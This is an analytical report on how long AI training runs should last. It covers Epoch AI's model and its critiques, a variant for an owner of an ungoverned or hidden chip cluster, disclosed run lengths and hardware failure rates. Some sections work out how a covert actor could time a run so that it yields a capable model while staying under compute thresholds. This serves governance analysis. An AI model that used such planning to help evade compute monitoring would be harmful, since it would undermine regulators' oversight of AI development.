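The basic version leaves out growing budgets, improving methods and the option of adding chips, and the variants introduce these one at a time. Every version assumes that developers work to a fixed deadline, that progress is smooth and predictable, and that developers buy their chips instead of renting them. The versions with improving methods also assume that a run keeps the methods it started with.

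The deadline is the easiest of these to object to, because researchers are often happy to wait a little longer for a better model, and few have a date after which the model is worthless. Sevilla and colleagues reply that competition has the same effect as a deadline. Many companies start training runs at different times, and in any given quarter the one that releases the model trained with the most compute will be the one whose run was closest to the best length. Companies that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind, even if nobody in the industry has done the calculation.

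This reply works best when the competitors have similar budgets. A run a quarter as long as the ideal still delivers 53% of the maximum compute the same budget could buy, so a company with twice its rival's budget could train for that long and still use more compute than the rival (own arithmetic). The reply also depends on the models with the most compute being the most impressive, which is less obvious now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP.

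Most of what the model leaves out would make runs shorter. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique from 2023, points out that developers also want to finish quickly, which can only make runs end sooner. In a later comment on the critique, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still expected an upper bound of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and methods kept improving at recent rates.

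Chips improve when a new generation comes out and change little in between, so smooth progress describes them poorly. According to the critique, new generations arrive every one to two years, so most training runs are too short for a delay to make better chips available. Sevilla and colleagues expected that modeling this stepwise pattern would shift the best run length by a few months at most.

Epoch AI's price data show how large the steps can be. Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price, H100s offered 0.80 times as much compute per dollar in early 2023 and 0.89 times as much in spring 2024. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's next generation, the GB200, offered 1.72 times as much. A developer who wanted a model by the end of 2026 would have got about a quarter less compute by waiting from early 2023 until spring 2024 than by buying immediately, but nearly a fifth more by waiting for the GB200 (own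 arithmetic). The best time to start a long run is therefore just after a new generation arrives, and the formula is right only on average.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports that members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said jumps in hardware and methods were too hard to forecast for anyone to plan around them. Sevilla and colleagues think uncertainty is another reason for shorter runs, since an investor who does not know what is coming should avoid tying up money in long projects.

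Renting changes the model's result more drastically. A developer who rents pays for chip time, and a thousand chips for a month cost about the same as a hundred chips for ten months. Because prices fall, the cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous number of chips for a very short run. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their formula does not cover a developer who rents a small part of the available capacity. They left this case out because they were interested in the largest runs, which they expected to happen mostly on purchased chips.

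The critique extends this objection to purchased chips. A company can use its chips for other work after a run, or rent them out, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than the formula implies. Developers still can't keep shortening runs by adding chips, because only so many chips can usefully share one training run. Renting and reuse both favour shorter runs, so they make the formula a worse prediction of what developers will do but don't raise its upper limit on run length. After comparing the model with real runs, the critique similarly concludes that the model misdescribes how developers choose run lengths, but that most of its upper bounds remain plausible.

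The model assumes that developers cannot change their methods during a run. This is the only assumption that, if wrong, could make long runs considerably more attractive. Developers can change some things during a run, and OpenAI did so repeatedly while training OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a ten-month run with about twenty major changes to the model or the game environment. The team called these changes "surgery" because they were meant to preserve the skill the system had already learned. Starting again after every change would have taken 40 months by the team's naive estimate.

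At the end, OpenAI trained a second system from scratch with the final methods and the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the resources. Surgery had made it possible to update the long run, but that system levelled off at a lower skill than the new one reached. The comparison favors the short run, since the team discovered many of its methods during the long one. Some of the changes during the long run were to the game itself, and these have no close equivalent in training a language model.

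Perfect updating would raise the limit but not remove it. If a developer with a fixed set of chips could adopt every new method as soon as it appeared, and each method improved only the training done after its adoption, the best length would be ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S. This is two years instead of 1.2 with the 2022 rates, and 17 months instead of 8.6 with the 2025 rates (own arithmetic). The early months would still be worth less than the later ones, because the developer would spend them training with inferior methods on chips that could have been better.

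## The model applied to an actor who cannot buy more chips

Every developer in the published model has money and chooses when to spend it on chips. The owner of an ungoverned cluster may not have that choice. If all new AI chips come with monitoring, or export controls put them out of reach, the owner is limited to the ungoverned chips they already have, and waiting will not get them more or faster ones.

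### Only better methods reward waiting

Sevilla and colleagues multiply the speed that a dollar buys by the budget, the efficiency of the methods and the time left before the deadline. For an owner who cannot buy chips, speed and budget collapse into a constant, C, the number of operations the cluster performs in a year. Only the methods still improve with a later start date S:

effective compute by the deadline = A₀ × e^(gS) × C × (T − S)

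A₀ is the efficiency of today's methods, and g now includes only improvements in methods. The best run length is again 1/g, which is 11 months if methods improve threefold a year. This figure and all other results for a fixed stock of chips are this report's own calculations.

An actor who cannot buy more chips should train for 11 months, which is not much longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI calculated for developers who can. The difference is small because better chips supplied only about a fifth of the combined growth rate in Epoch AI's calculation. The 11-month figure applies to clusters of any size, though an owner with ten thousand chips gets a far better model than an owner with ten.

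### How fast methods improve for a small cluster

Estimates of g differ so much that the best run length could be a few months or a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, but their results range from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which family of Llama models they use to estimate the effect of extra compute. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and describes this as a guess that might change from day to day.

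| Yearly improvement in methods | Growth rate g | Best run length | Result of a two-year run, relative to the best possible by the same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 30 months | 100% (starting at once is best) |
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 17 months | 94% |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 11 months | 66% |
| 6-fold | 1.79 | 7 months | 27% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 5 months | 13% |

The rate of improvement in methods, g, may also be rising. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops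 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. When g changes over time, the best run length is 1/g, using the value of g on the day training starts. If g doubled, so that methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best run would shrink from 11 months to five and a half.

These estimates may be too high for an owner whose cluster stays the same size, because they mostly describe an industry whose training runs grow every year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Combining these experiments with other published results, they estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed at small scales by a factor of less than 100 between 2012 and 2023. That is about 1.5-fold a year at most (own arithmetic).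 An earlier study had put the total gain at 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, and they adopted Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the total gain rose to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

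A company that keeps expanding its runs therefore gets more out of the transformer every year without discovering anything new, while an owner with a fixed cluster gets that benefit once. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with sparse models trained on ever more compute. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

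The 1.5-fold figure is probably too low for a cluster large enough to concern a regulator. It applies to runs of around 10^16 operations, a billion times smaller than a year's training on 1,000 H100s. The study also covers no innovations after 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and includes no experiments on better training data, which the Epoch AI essay describes as one of the two main sources of progress. A best run length of 30 months is possible, but only if methods improve more slowly than most estimates suggest.

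### What a run that is too long costs

For a run that ends on the deadline, effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL). If the run is k times the best length, gL equals k, and dividing by the maximum gives:

share of the best result = k × e^(1 − k)

The factor k is the extra training time, and e^(1 − k) is the penalty for starting with older methods. At twice the best length, the owner trains for twice as long with methods that are 2.7 times less efficient. The result is 74% of the best possible, the same as for a developer who buys chips. This falls to 41% at three times the best length, 20% at four and 9% at five.

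These losses are smaller than they look, because the best result a fixed cluster can achieve also improves every year. At threefold annual progress, an owner who trains for 22 months instead of 11 gets a model that ideal timing would have produced 3.4 months earlier. An owner who trains for 33 months ends up about ten months behind. Someone with other reasons to start early, or no clear idea of g, could therefore reasonably train for up to twice the limit.

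At the same rate, an owner of 1,000 H100s who has two years would do best to wait 13 months and train for the remaining 11. The late run would perform 1.1 × 10^25 operations, compared with 2.5 × 10^25 for a run that used the full two years, but it would produce a better model because its methods would be 3.3 times as efficient. A legal threshold in unadjusted FLOP would rank the two-year run higher, even though its model would be worse.

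Good timing does not help the owner keep up with leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the gap in effective compute will widen fivefold a year whatever run length the owner picks, because both sides benefit from better methods but only the leading developers add compute. The gap may be widening more slowly now, since the Epoch AI essay reports that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

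### Reaching a fixed target soonest

An owner who wants a particular ability has no deadline and simply wants to finish as early as possible. Suppose that a run started today would take L₀ years. After a wait of t years, better methods will have shortened it to L₀ × e^(−gt), so:

finishing time = t + L₀ × e^(−gt)

As long as the run would take more than 1/g years, each month of waiting shortens it by more than a month, so the owner finishes sooner by waiting. The best wait is therefore (1/g) × ln(gL₀) years, the same as for a buyer waiting for faster chips, and the owner finishes after (1/g) × [1 + ln(gL₀)] years.

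A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s four years. The table shows how soon their owner could have an equally capable model. The last column shows what happens if the owner waits 1.35 years, the best choice at threefold progress, and methods turn out to improve at some other rate (own arithmetic):

| Yearly improvement in methods | Best wait (years) | Training (years) | Finish (years from now) | Finish after waiting 1.35 years regardless |
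|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.35 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.19 | 2.47 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| 2-fold | 1.47 | 1.44 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| 3-fold | 1.35 | 0.91 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 6-fold | 1.10 | 0.56 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| 10-fold | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 1.53 |

The rate of progress strongly affects when the owner finishes but has little effect on how long the owner should wait. For a four-year job, waiting about 16 months is close to ideal at any rate from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and is a serious mistake only if methods stop improving altogether.

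Waiting for better methods helps only if the owner's goal is a model with a particular ability. Better methods do not reduce the time a cluster needs to perform 10^25 operations, so an owner who wanted exactly that amount of compute should start immediately. For a regulator, the distinction matters because a hidden cluster may be able to produce a dangerous model years before it could cross a legal threshold set in operations.

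The right rate for a fixed target may also be higher than the usual estimates. Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher identifies the model that reached each score on a benchmark index with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and fits a line through the results. The compute needed falls 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averages the scores. Scher expects a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, the owner of the four-year job would wait ten months, train for four and finish in 14 months.

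Scher calls this a quick analysis that may contain major mistakes. The fitted rates for individual scores range from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, and a critic in the comments argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable. The critic also thought the estimates were too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic considered a threefold rate too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

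If methods keep improving, the size of the cluster matters much less than it would with fixed methods. With today's methods, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP would keep 1,000 H100s busy for eight years and 100 H100s for eighty. If methods become three times as efficient each year and training starts at the best time, the larger cluster would finish in 2.9 years and the smaller in 5.0, including the wait before training. Each tenfold cut in chips adds only 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a similar calculation, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that monitoring must either start with a large share of the world's compute or expand over time.

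These finishing times become less reliable as the cluster gets smaller. The owner of the hundred chips would need methods almost 90 times as efficient as today's that also work on a run of about 10^24 FLOP. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt that gains measured on large runs would carry over to one this small. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the same owner would need 11 years, and each tenfold cut in chips would add another 5.7 years.

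### Older versions of the calculation

In the 1999 paper by Gottbrath and colleagues, 26 months takes the place of 1/g. Someone whose calculation would take 41.2 months if started now finishes soonest by waiting a year before starting, which saves 3.25 months. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a thesis on the vibrations of stars, cites the paper's 26-month rule in discussing what computer cluster to build next.

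Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, a guide to the pitfalls of computer modelling, describes the choice as a race between two groups. One buys the most powerful computer available and starts at once, while the other waits for a faster machine. The first group wins if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years, which is again 26 months. Frenkel assumes that nobody upgrades a computer mid-calculation and calls this assumption "somewhat unrealistic".

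In both papers, the scientists who wait keep their money and can spend all of it later. An owner who waits with a fixed stock of chips loses the work the chips could have done in the meantime. The owner is also relying on better algorithms, which are harder to predict than better hardware. Frenkel points out that a scientist in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to forecast the size of today's simulations fairly accurately, but could not have foreseen the new algorithms, some of which brought even larger gains.

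Interstellar travel is a closer match to the fixed target, since a star stays where it is while ships get faster. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) considered travellers who put off a voyage to Barnard's Star because they expect faster ships to overtake them, and found that one departure date gives the earliest arrival. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) worked through an example in which speeds double every 15 years. Travellers whose journey would take 100 years at today's speeds should wait 33 years, and will arrive 55 years from now. If the journey would take less than 21.6 years, which is 1/g at that rate, they should leave immediately.

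Once a training run would take 1/g or less, nobody with the same chips can finish sooner by starting later. Similarly, in Kennedy's and Heller's calculations, a later probe arrives first only if the earlier one leaves before the best date. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) proposes instead that a later probe will arrive first no matter when the earlier one leaves.

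Heller also considers a limit on progress. No ship can exceed the speed of light, so speeds cannot keep doubling, and the best departure is slightly earlier than the simple formula suggests. A chip owner who expected progress in methods to level off would have the same reason to start sooner.

### When waiting stops paying

Waiting helps the owner only if they learn of better methods, and companies have reasons to keep those methods secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

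Secrecy that only delays when the owner learns of new methods does not change the best run length. An owner who learns of every method a year late always has worse methods, but they improve at the same rate as everyone else's. If some methods never leak, g is lower and the owner should start earlier, and if none leak, the owner gains nothing by waiting.

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, lets an owner benefit from secret methods without knowing them. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of a Google language model. It kept 97% of the original's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. An owner can therefore gain by waiting even when developers publish nothing, as long as the owner can use the developers' newest models.

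Regulation could also slow the progress that makes waiting worthwhile. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow the improvement of methods. If an international agreement reduced that improvement to 1.1-fold a year, the best run length would be more than ten years. An owner planning a four-year run would then have no reason to wait, and the owner of any hidden cluster would do best to start as soon as the agreement took effect.

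An owner who could adopt each new method during the run would also have no reason to wait. With threefold progress each year, they would finish the four-year job in about a year and a half.

Waiting is also risky because the owner could lose the chips in the meantime. If the authorities seized the cluster after 16 months, an owner who had left it idle would have nothing, while one who had started immediately would have a checkpoint a third of the way through the run. Chips fail with age, which is another reason to start early.

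Unlike Gottbrath's astronomers, who could spend their money only once, an owner with a fixed stock of chips can start a run today and drop it if better methods appear. If methods improve threefold a year, the four-year run would still have 2.65 years to go after 16 months, while a fresh run with the latest methods would take 11 months, so the owner would start again. If methods had not improved, the owner would carry on and finish after four years, instead of the 5.35 years it would have taken after waiting 16 months to start. Starting early uses electricity, wears the chips and may add to the risk of discovery.

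The owner could instead spend the 16 months on experiments, which a small cluster rarely has enough chip time to run. The final run would then use about 40% of all chip time up to the end of that run, still a larger share than final runs took at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax.

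## How long real training runs have lasted

No published AI training run has lasted several years. The longest took between six and ten months, depending on how one counts, and most were far shorter. Runs have been getting longer, though, and the largest may now be close to the limit that Sevilla and colleagues derived.

### The trend since 2020

In 2025, Epoch AI measured the trend in training time across 38 large language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found growth of about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5. If the trend continues, training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029 because the trend and the limit are both uncertain.

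On this trend, a leading model took about three weeks to train in early 2020 and four months in early 2025, and one published at the end of 2026 would take seven and a half months. The date when the trend crosses the limit on run length depends heavily on what that limit is. If methods improve sixfold a year, the limit is 5.5 months, and the trend passed it around January 2026 (all our own arithmetic). In that case, the leading developers either stopped lengthening their runs about a year ago or now train for longer than is efficient under the assumptions used to calculate the limit.

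Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a flat limit of one year instead. It projects that frontier runs will reach that limit around 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2036. The data behind such estimates are thin. Only 19 of the 42 frontier models in this analysis had estimates of both compute and duration.

The same analysis separates the effects of longer runs and bigger clusters. Training compute for frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year. If every run had lasted exactly one year, it would have grown about 3.2-fold. When runs stop getting longer, leading developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth. If they accept slower growth, the owner of a small cluster will fall behind by a factor of about three each year instead of about five.

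### Run lengths disclosed since 2025

It is unclear whether the trend has held. The four months it implies for early 2025 agree with Epoch AI's rough assumption for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February after an estimated 90 to 165 days of training. There is much less evidence for later models, because the developers who publish run lengths are mostly public institutions and small companies.

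The largest of these public runs produced Apertus, an open Swiss model released in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main run took roughly three months on a national supercomputer. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that repeating it would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. This estimate implies about 21% utilisation (own arithmetic), half of what calculations for ungoverned clusters usually assume.

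*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, gives an unusually detailed timetable. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days. Pre-training and the shorter stages that follow it took 47 of those days, and post-training took the other nine. During post-training, the developers ran several stages more than once to find good settings and lost at least a day to instability.

Among the smaller runs, *EngGPT2* (2026) describes 23 days of pre-training on at most 512 A100s, Nvidia's generation before the H100. *SHARE* (2026), a project building models for the humanities and social sciences, trained its smaller model on only eight A100s for 656 hours.

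| Model | Chips | Length of main run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus*, 70 billion parameters | Up to 4,096 GH200s | About 3 months | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion | 512, then 1,024 H100s | 47 days | About 1.1 × 10^24 (own arithmetic) |
| *EngGPT2* | Up to 512 A100s | 23 days | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| *SHARE*, 4 billion | 8 A100s | 27 days | Roughly 10^21 (own arithmetic) |

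All four runs are far shorter than the trend predicts, but none of the models is close in size to the five largest of its time. Even Apertus used less than 10^25 FLOP.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters released in June 2026, comes closer to the frontier. NVIDIA (2026) gives its dates as December 2025 to April 2026. If those dates cover all the training, the run lasted at most five months, compared with a little over six on the trend line (own arithmetic). The dates are imprecise, however, because NVIDIA says on the same page that some of the training data run up to May.

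Grok 5 may be an exception in the other direction. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceX was training seven models at its Colossus 2 site, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion (凤凰网, *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). Either of those two could become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December. If one of their runs has continued since April, it has lasted eight months, slightly above the trend. But the delay may have other causes. Musk's engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the training software, and in August Musk announced plans to add 25 years of SpaceX's engineering data, which could well have meant restarting the run.

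The trend toward longer training runs may have continued or stalled. In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed longer training as one cause of growth in training compute, along with more and better chips.

Run length is also becoming harder to define. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced the stronger Olmo 3.1. This could count as one run with a release in the middle or as two runs. A company that works this way can train the same model for a long time without making customers wait.

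### The 2023 test of the model

The trend shows that runs are approaching the limit, but it does not show whether developers choose run lengths for the reasons the model gives. The 2023 critique of the model tested this directly. Its author, a student mentored by a researcher at Epoch AI, combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs. Only 95 had enough information to use, mostly because the datasets did not include training times for the others.

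The longest of the 95 runs dated from 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months. The critique compared it with four versions of the limit. The run exceeded the strictest, 5.4 months, which assumes that chips and methods improve and budgets grow. It was shorter than the other three, which ranged from 9.1 months to 3.6 years.

The one failure is not very damaging, because the 5.4-month figure assumes that methods improve about 2.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). With the original article's slower rate, the same version gives 6.5 months and the run fits. But the dataset may understate the run's length. The run's date and recorded length suggest that it was OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, which took ten months by the calendar. If so, it also exceeded the 9.1-month limit.

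The critique also found that the average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed each dollar bought. Developers making the trade-off in the model, where they accept a shorter run to get better chips, would usually train on recent hardware instead. Bigger projects were no more careful, as chips were just as old in runs longer than 100 hours and averaged three years out of date in runs above 10^20 FLOP.

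Longer runs also did not use worse chips. The model predicts that, among runs from the same year, those that started earlier and lasted longer would have used chips with less speed per dollar. But this pattern appeared only in 2016, a year with four data points.

Longer runs also delivered much more compute per dollar, with run length accounting for about 85% of the variation among the longer and larger runs. This is partly expected, because compute per dollar is chip speed per dollar multiplied by time, and the run lengths in the dataset differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the result suggests that most developers could have got more compute for their money by training for longer, and that they stopped for reasons other than compute per dollar.

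The author also emailed researchers to ask how they chose run lengths. Many did not reply, and many of those who did said they could not discuss it. The members of EleutherAI who called progress too hard to plan around also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. If this is true, the run grew longer by accident.

The author was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribed how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it would continue to do so. Most of its limits held up when tested, but many other models would fit the same data, and the test was weak for any limit that hardly any run approached.

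As an alternative, the author suggested a soft limit of six months, based only on the record of past runs. Extrapolating the trend in each year's longest run gave 6.6 months for 2030. Epoch AI's trend line for leading language models passes that length in the summer of 2026 (own arithmetic). The estimates differ so much because the critique's dataset covers all kinds of AI systems, and the average run in it did not get longer over time.

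### Why companies stop early

In the later comment on the critique, the member of Epoch AI defended the model as an upper limit and cited better data showing that run lengths for notable models had grown by around 30% a year over the previous decade. Emberson (2024) had also reported this rise in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*. Large runs, such as the one for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3, took up to 90 days, so the trend would lead to nine-month runs by the end of the decade.

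The comment suggests that developers weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release. If so, run length depends mostly on competitors, and 1/g is only an upper limit that few companies have reason to approach. This explains the critique's findings better than the original model does, because a company worried about its release date will train on whatever chips it has.

Grok 5 shows how much a delay can hurt a developer's competitive position. In November 2025, Musk predicted that it would be the best model in the world by every measure, and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. A year later, according to 凤凰网, Musk conceded that the current Grok 4.8 was weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and thought Grok 5 might need another two or three months. By early December, sample outputs were circulating online that some users attributed to Opus 5.6, an unreleased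 successor to Opus 5.5. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Musk says he plans frequent releases.

Long runs also tie up chips that their owner could rent out. SpaceX trains Grok models at Colossus 2 and also supplies computing power from that site to Anthropic, under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips. The company can use the contract prices to calculate how much revenue it gives up for each extra month of training on such chips.

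Finally, a company in a hurry can often use more chips instead of more time. Even the public team behind Apertus did this. Coles and colleagues describe how its supercomputing centre moved machines from other scientific work to finish in time for the planned release.

### What the record says about an ungoverned actor

These reasons for stopping early apply weakly, if at all, to a state program or a covert group. Such a developer has no market share to lose and no spare chips to speed up the run. It also cannot openly rent out smuggled chips between runs, so leaving them on one job for another year costs it little beyond electricity and wear.

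The lack of multi-year runs on record is therefore weak evidence that they would fail. Even if a three-year run were technically straightforward, companies would avoid it for fear of releasing an outdated model. A covert run would not appear in the record whether it succeeded or failed.

Academic groups have few chips and no customers, but they provide limited evidence about long runs because they rarely control their chips for long enough to try one. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of French-English models whose developers had a fixed three-month window on a national cluster, including time for data transfer and setup. *SHARE* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was only 15% trained when the project published its report. One grant had paid for 20 H100s for about 225 hours. At 40% utilisation, the same 20 chips could finish the job in a little over two months (own arithmetic). The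 project lacked continued access to the chips, which the owner of an ungoverned cluster would have.

*Olmo 3* shows that a cluster almost identical to the 1,000 ungoverned H100s in the earlier examples can reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training. At the same pace, the cluster would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times as long as Olmo 3's initial pre-training took (own arithmetic).

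A two-year run would last more than twice as long as OpenAI Five's, which took ten calendar months, and more than four times as long as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5's. The owner of such a run would have no published example to learn from and would be the first to face whatever problems arise in the second year.

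## Interruptions from hardware faults

A cluster of 1,000 chips is likely to have a fault every day or two. Over a two-year run that adds up to hundreds of faults, any one of which can stop all the chips. Whether faults limit run length depends on how much work each stop destroys and how long the owner takes to restart training.

### Why one fault stops everything

The chips share the work of every training step, so none can start the next step until all have finished the current one. If one fails, the others wait for a message that never arrives. The failed chip may also have held a part of the model that no other chip had in memory. Operators therefore usually stop the whole job, replace the faulty server (a machine that typically holds eight chips) and restart every chip from the last checkpoint.

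When a fault stops a run, the chips sit idle while staff or software find the fault and reload the model from the last checkpoint. The chips then have to repeat whatever they did after that checkpoint. Saving checkpoints takes time even when nothing breaks, so more frequent saves reduce repeated work but add pauses.

Let c be the time that training pauses for each save, t the time between saves, and M the mean time to failure, which is how long a job runs on average before a fault stops it. A fault is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys t/2 of work:

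share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

best interval between saves = √(2cM)

share of time lost at that interval = √(2c/M)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule, after papers by John Young in 1974 and John Daly in 2006. It assumes that faults arrive at random and at a steady rate, and that a save takes much less time than M. If each restart takes time R, restarting adds roughly R/M to the loss.

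Doubling the number of chips halves M, so the share of time lost to saves and repeated work grows with the square root of the number of chips. Run length does not appear in the formulas, because a longer run has more faults but also does proportionally more training.

### How often large clusters fail

Most estimates of failure rates start from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. That is one every three hours, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 1,024 chips would stop every two days. Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. More than 90% of the run's time still went to useful training, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual intervention.

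Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies the checkpoint formula to this run. With a 2.5-second save every four minutes, Meta would have lost 2.1% of its time to saves and repeated work. Restarts would add another 2.7% (own arithmetic), using Epoch AI's rough estimate of five minutes to reload the model. Epoch AI also calculated that a cluster could grow to around 70 million chips before it spent more time on failures than on training if it kept checkpoints in ordinary storage, or 560 million if chips kept copies in one another's memory. A small ungoverned cluster would have too few chips to reach either limit.

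Data from Meta's research clusters are less encouraging. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months of jobs on two clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. It reports a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips and projects 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384. No single failure rate fits both numbers. The projection assumes 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, which implies 29 hours at 1,024 chips (own arithmetic). The paper also gives a mean time to failure of around ten hours for jobs on about 4,000 chips, longer than for jobs a quarter of that size. The 7.9-hour figure is probably best treated as a pessimistic case.

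Newer jobs have done better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an effective training share of up to 97% during a three-month run on 9,600 chips. ByteDance's system resolved 175 incidents in that run, 20 of which were deliberate restarts to change the code or data.

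The table converts these rates to a cluster of 1,024 chips. It leaves out ByteDance's deliberate restarts and assumes eight chips per server for Meta's 2026 job (own arithmetic). The last row comes from a smaller cluster in South Korea.

| Job or cluster | Chips in the job | Chip-hours per stop | Time between stops at 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | 135,000 | 5.5 days |
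| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 83,000 | 3.4 days |
| Meta, second research cluster | Varied | 82,000 | 3.3 days |
| ByteDance, one-month run | 9,600 | 74,000 | 3.0 days |
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 51,000 | 2.1 days |
| Meta, first research cluster | Varied | 30,000 | 1.2 days |
| Solar Open | 480 | 27,000 | 1.1 days |

### Training on 480 chips

The Korean cluster most closely resembles an ungoverned one. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses how the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Lablup supplied the cluster's management software. The training job used 60 servers with a total of 480 Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Three more servers were spares.

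Training stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or about once every 56 hours. The longest session lasted just over nine days. Lablup recorded 17 hardware failures in 55 days, including five in the links between chips in the same server.

Saving a checkpoint paused training for about 18 seconds during the main stage, and the operators saved every two and a quarter hours. They lost 0.2% of the time to saves and 2% to repeated work. Saving every 45 minutes, as the Young/Daly rule prescribes, would have cut the total lost time from 2.2% to 1.3% (own arithmetic). In the last stage, the operators saved more often, and the lost time came within a tenth of a percentage point of the minimum.

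Restarting the job was the bigger problem. Loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average, but the cluster was usually down for much longer. The median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic restarts worked and 3.3 hours in the 17 where staff had to step in. The longest downtime was 53 hours. Lablup attributes the long delays to failures at night and on weekends, when nobody could respond quickly.

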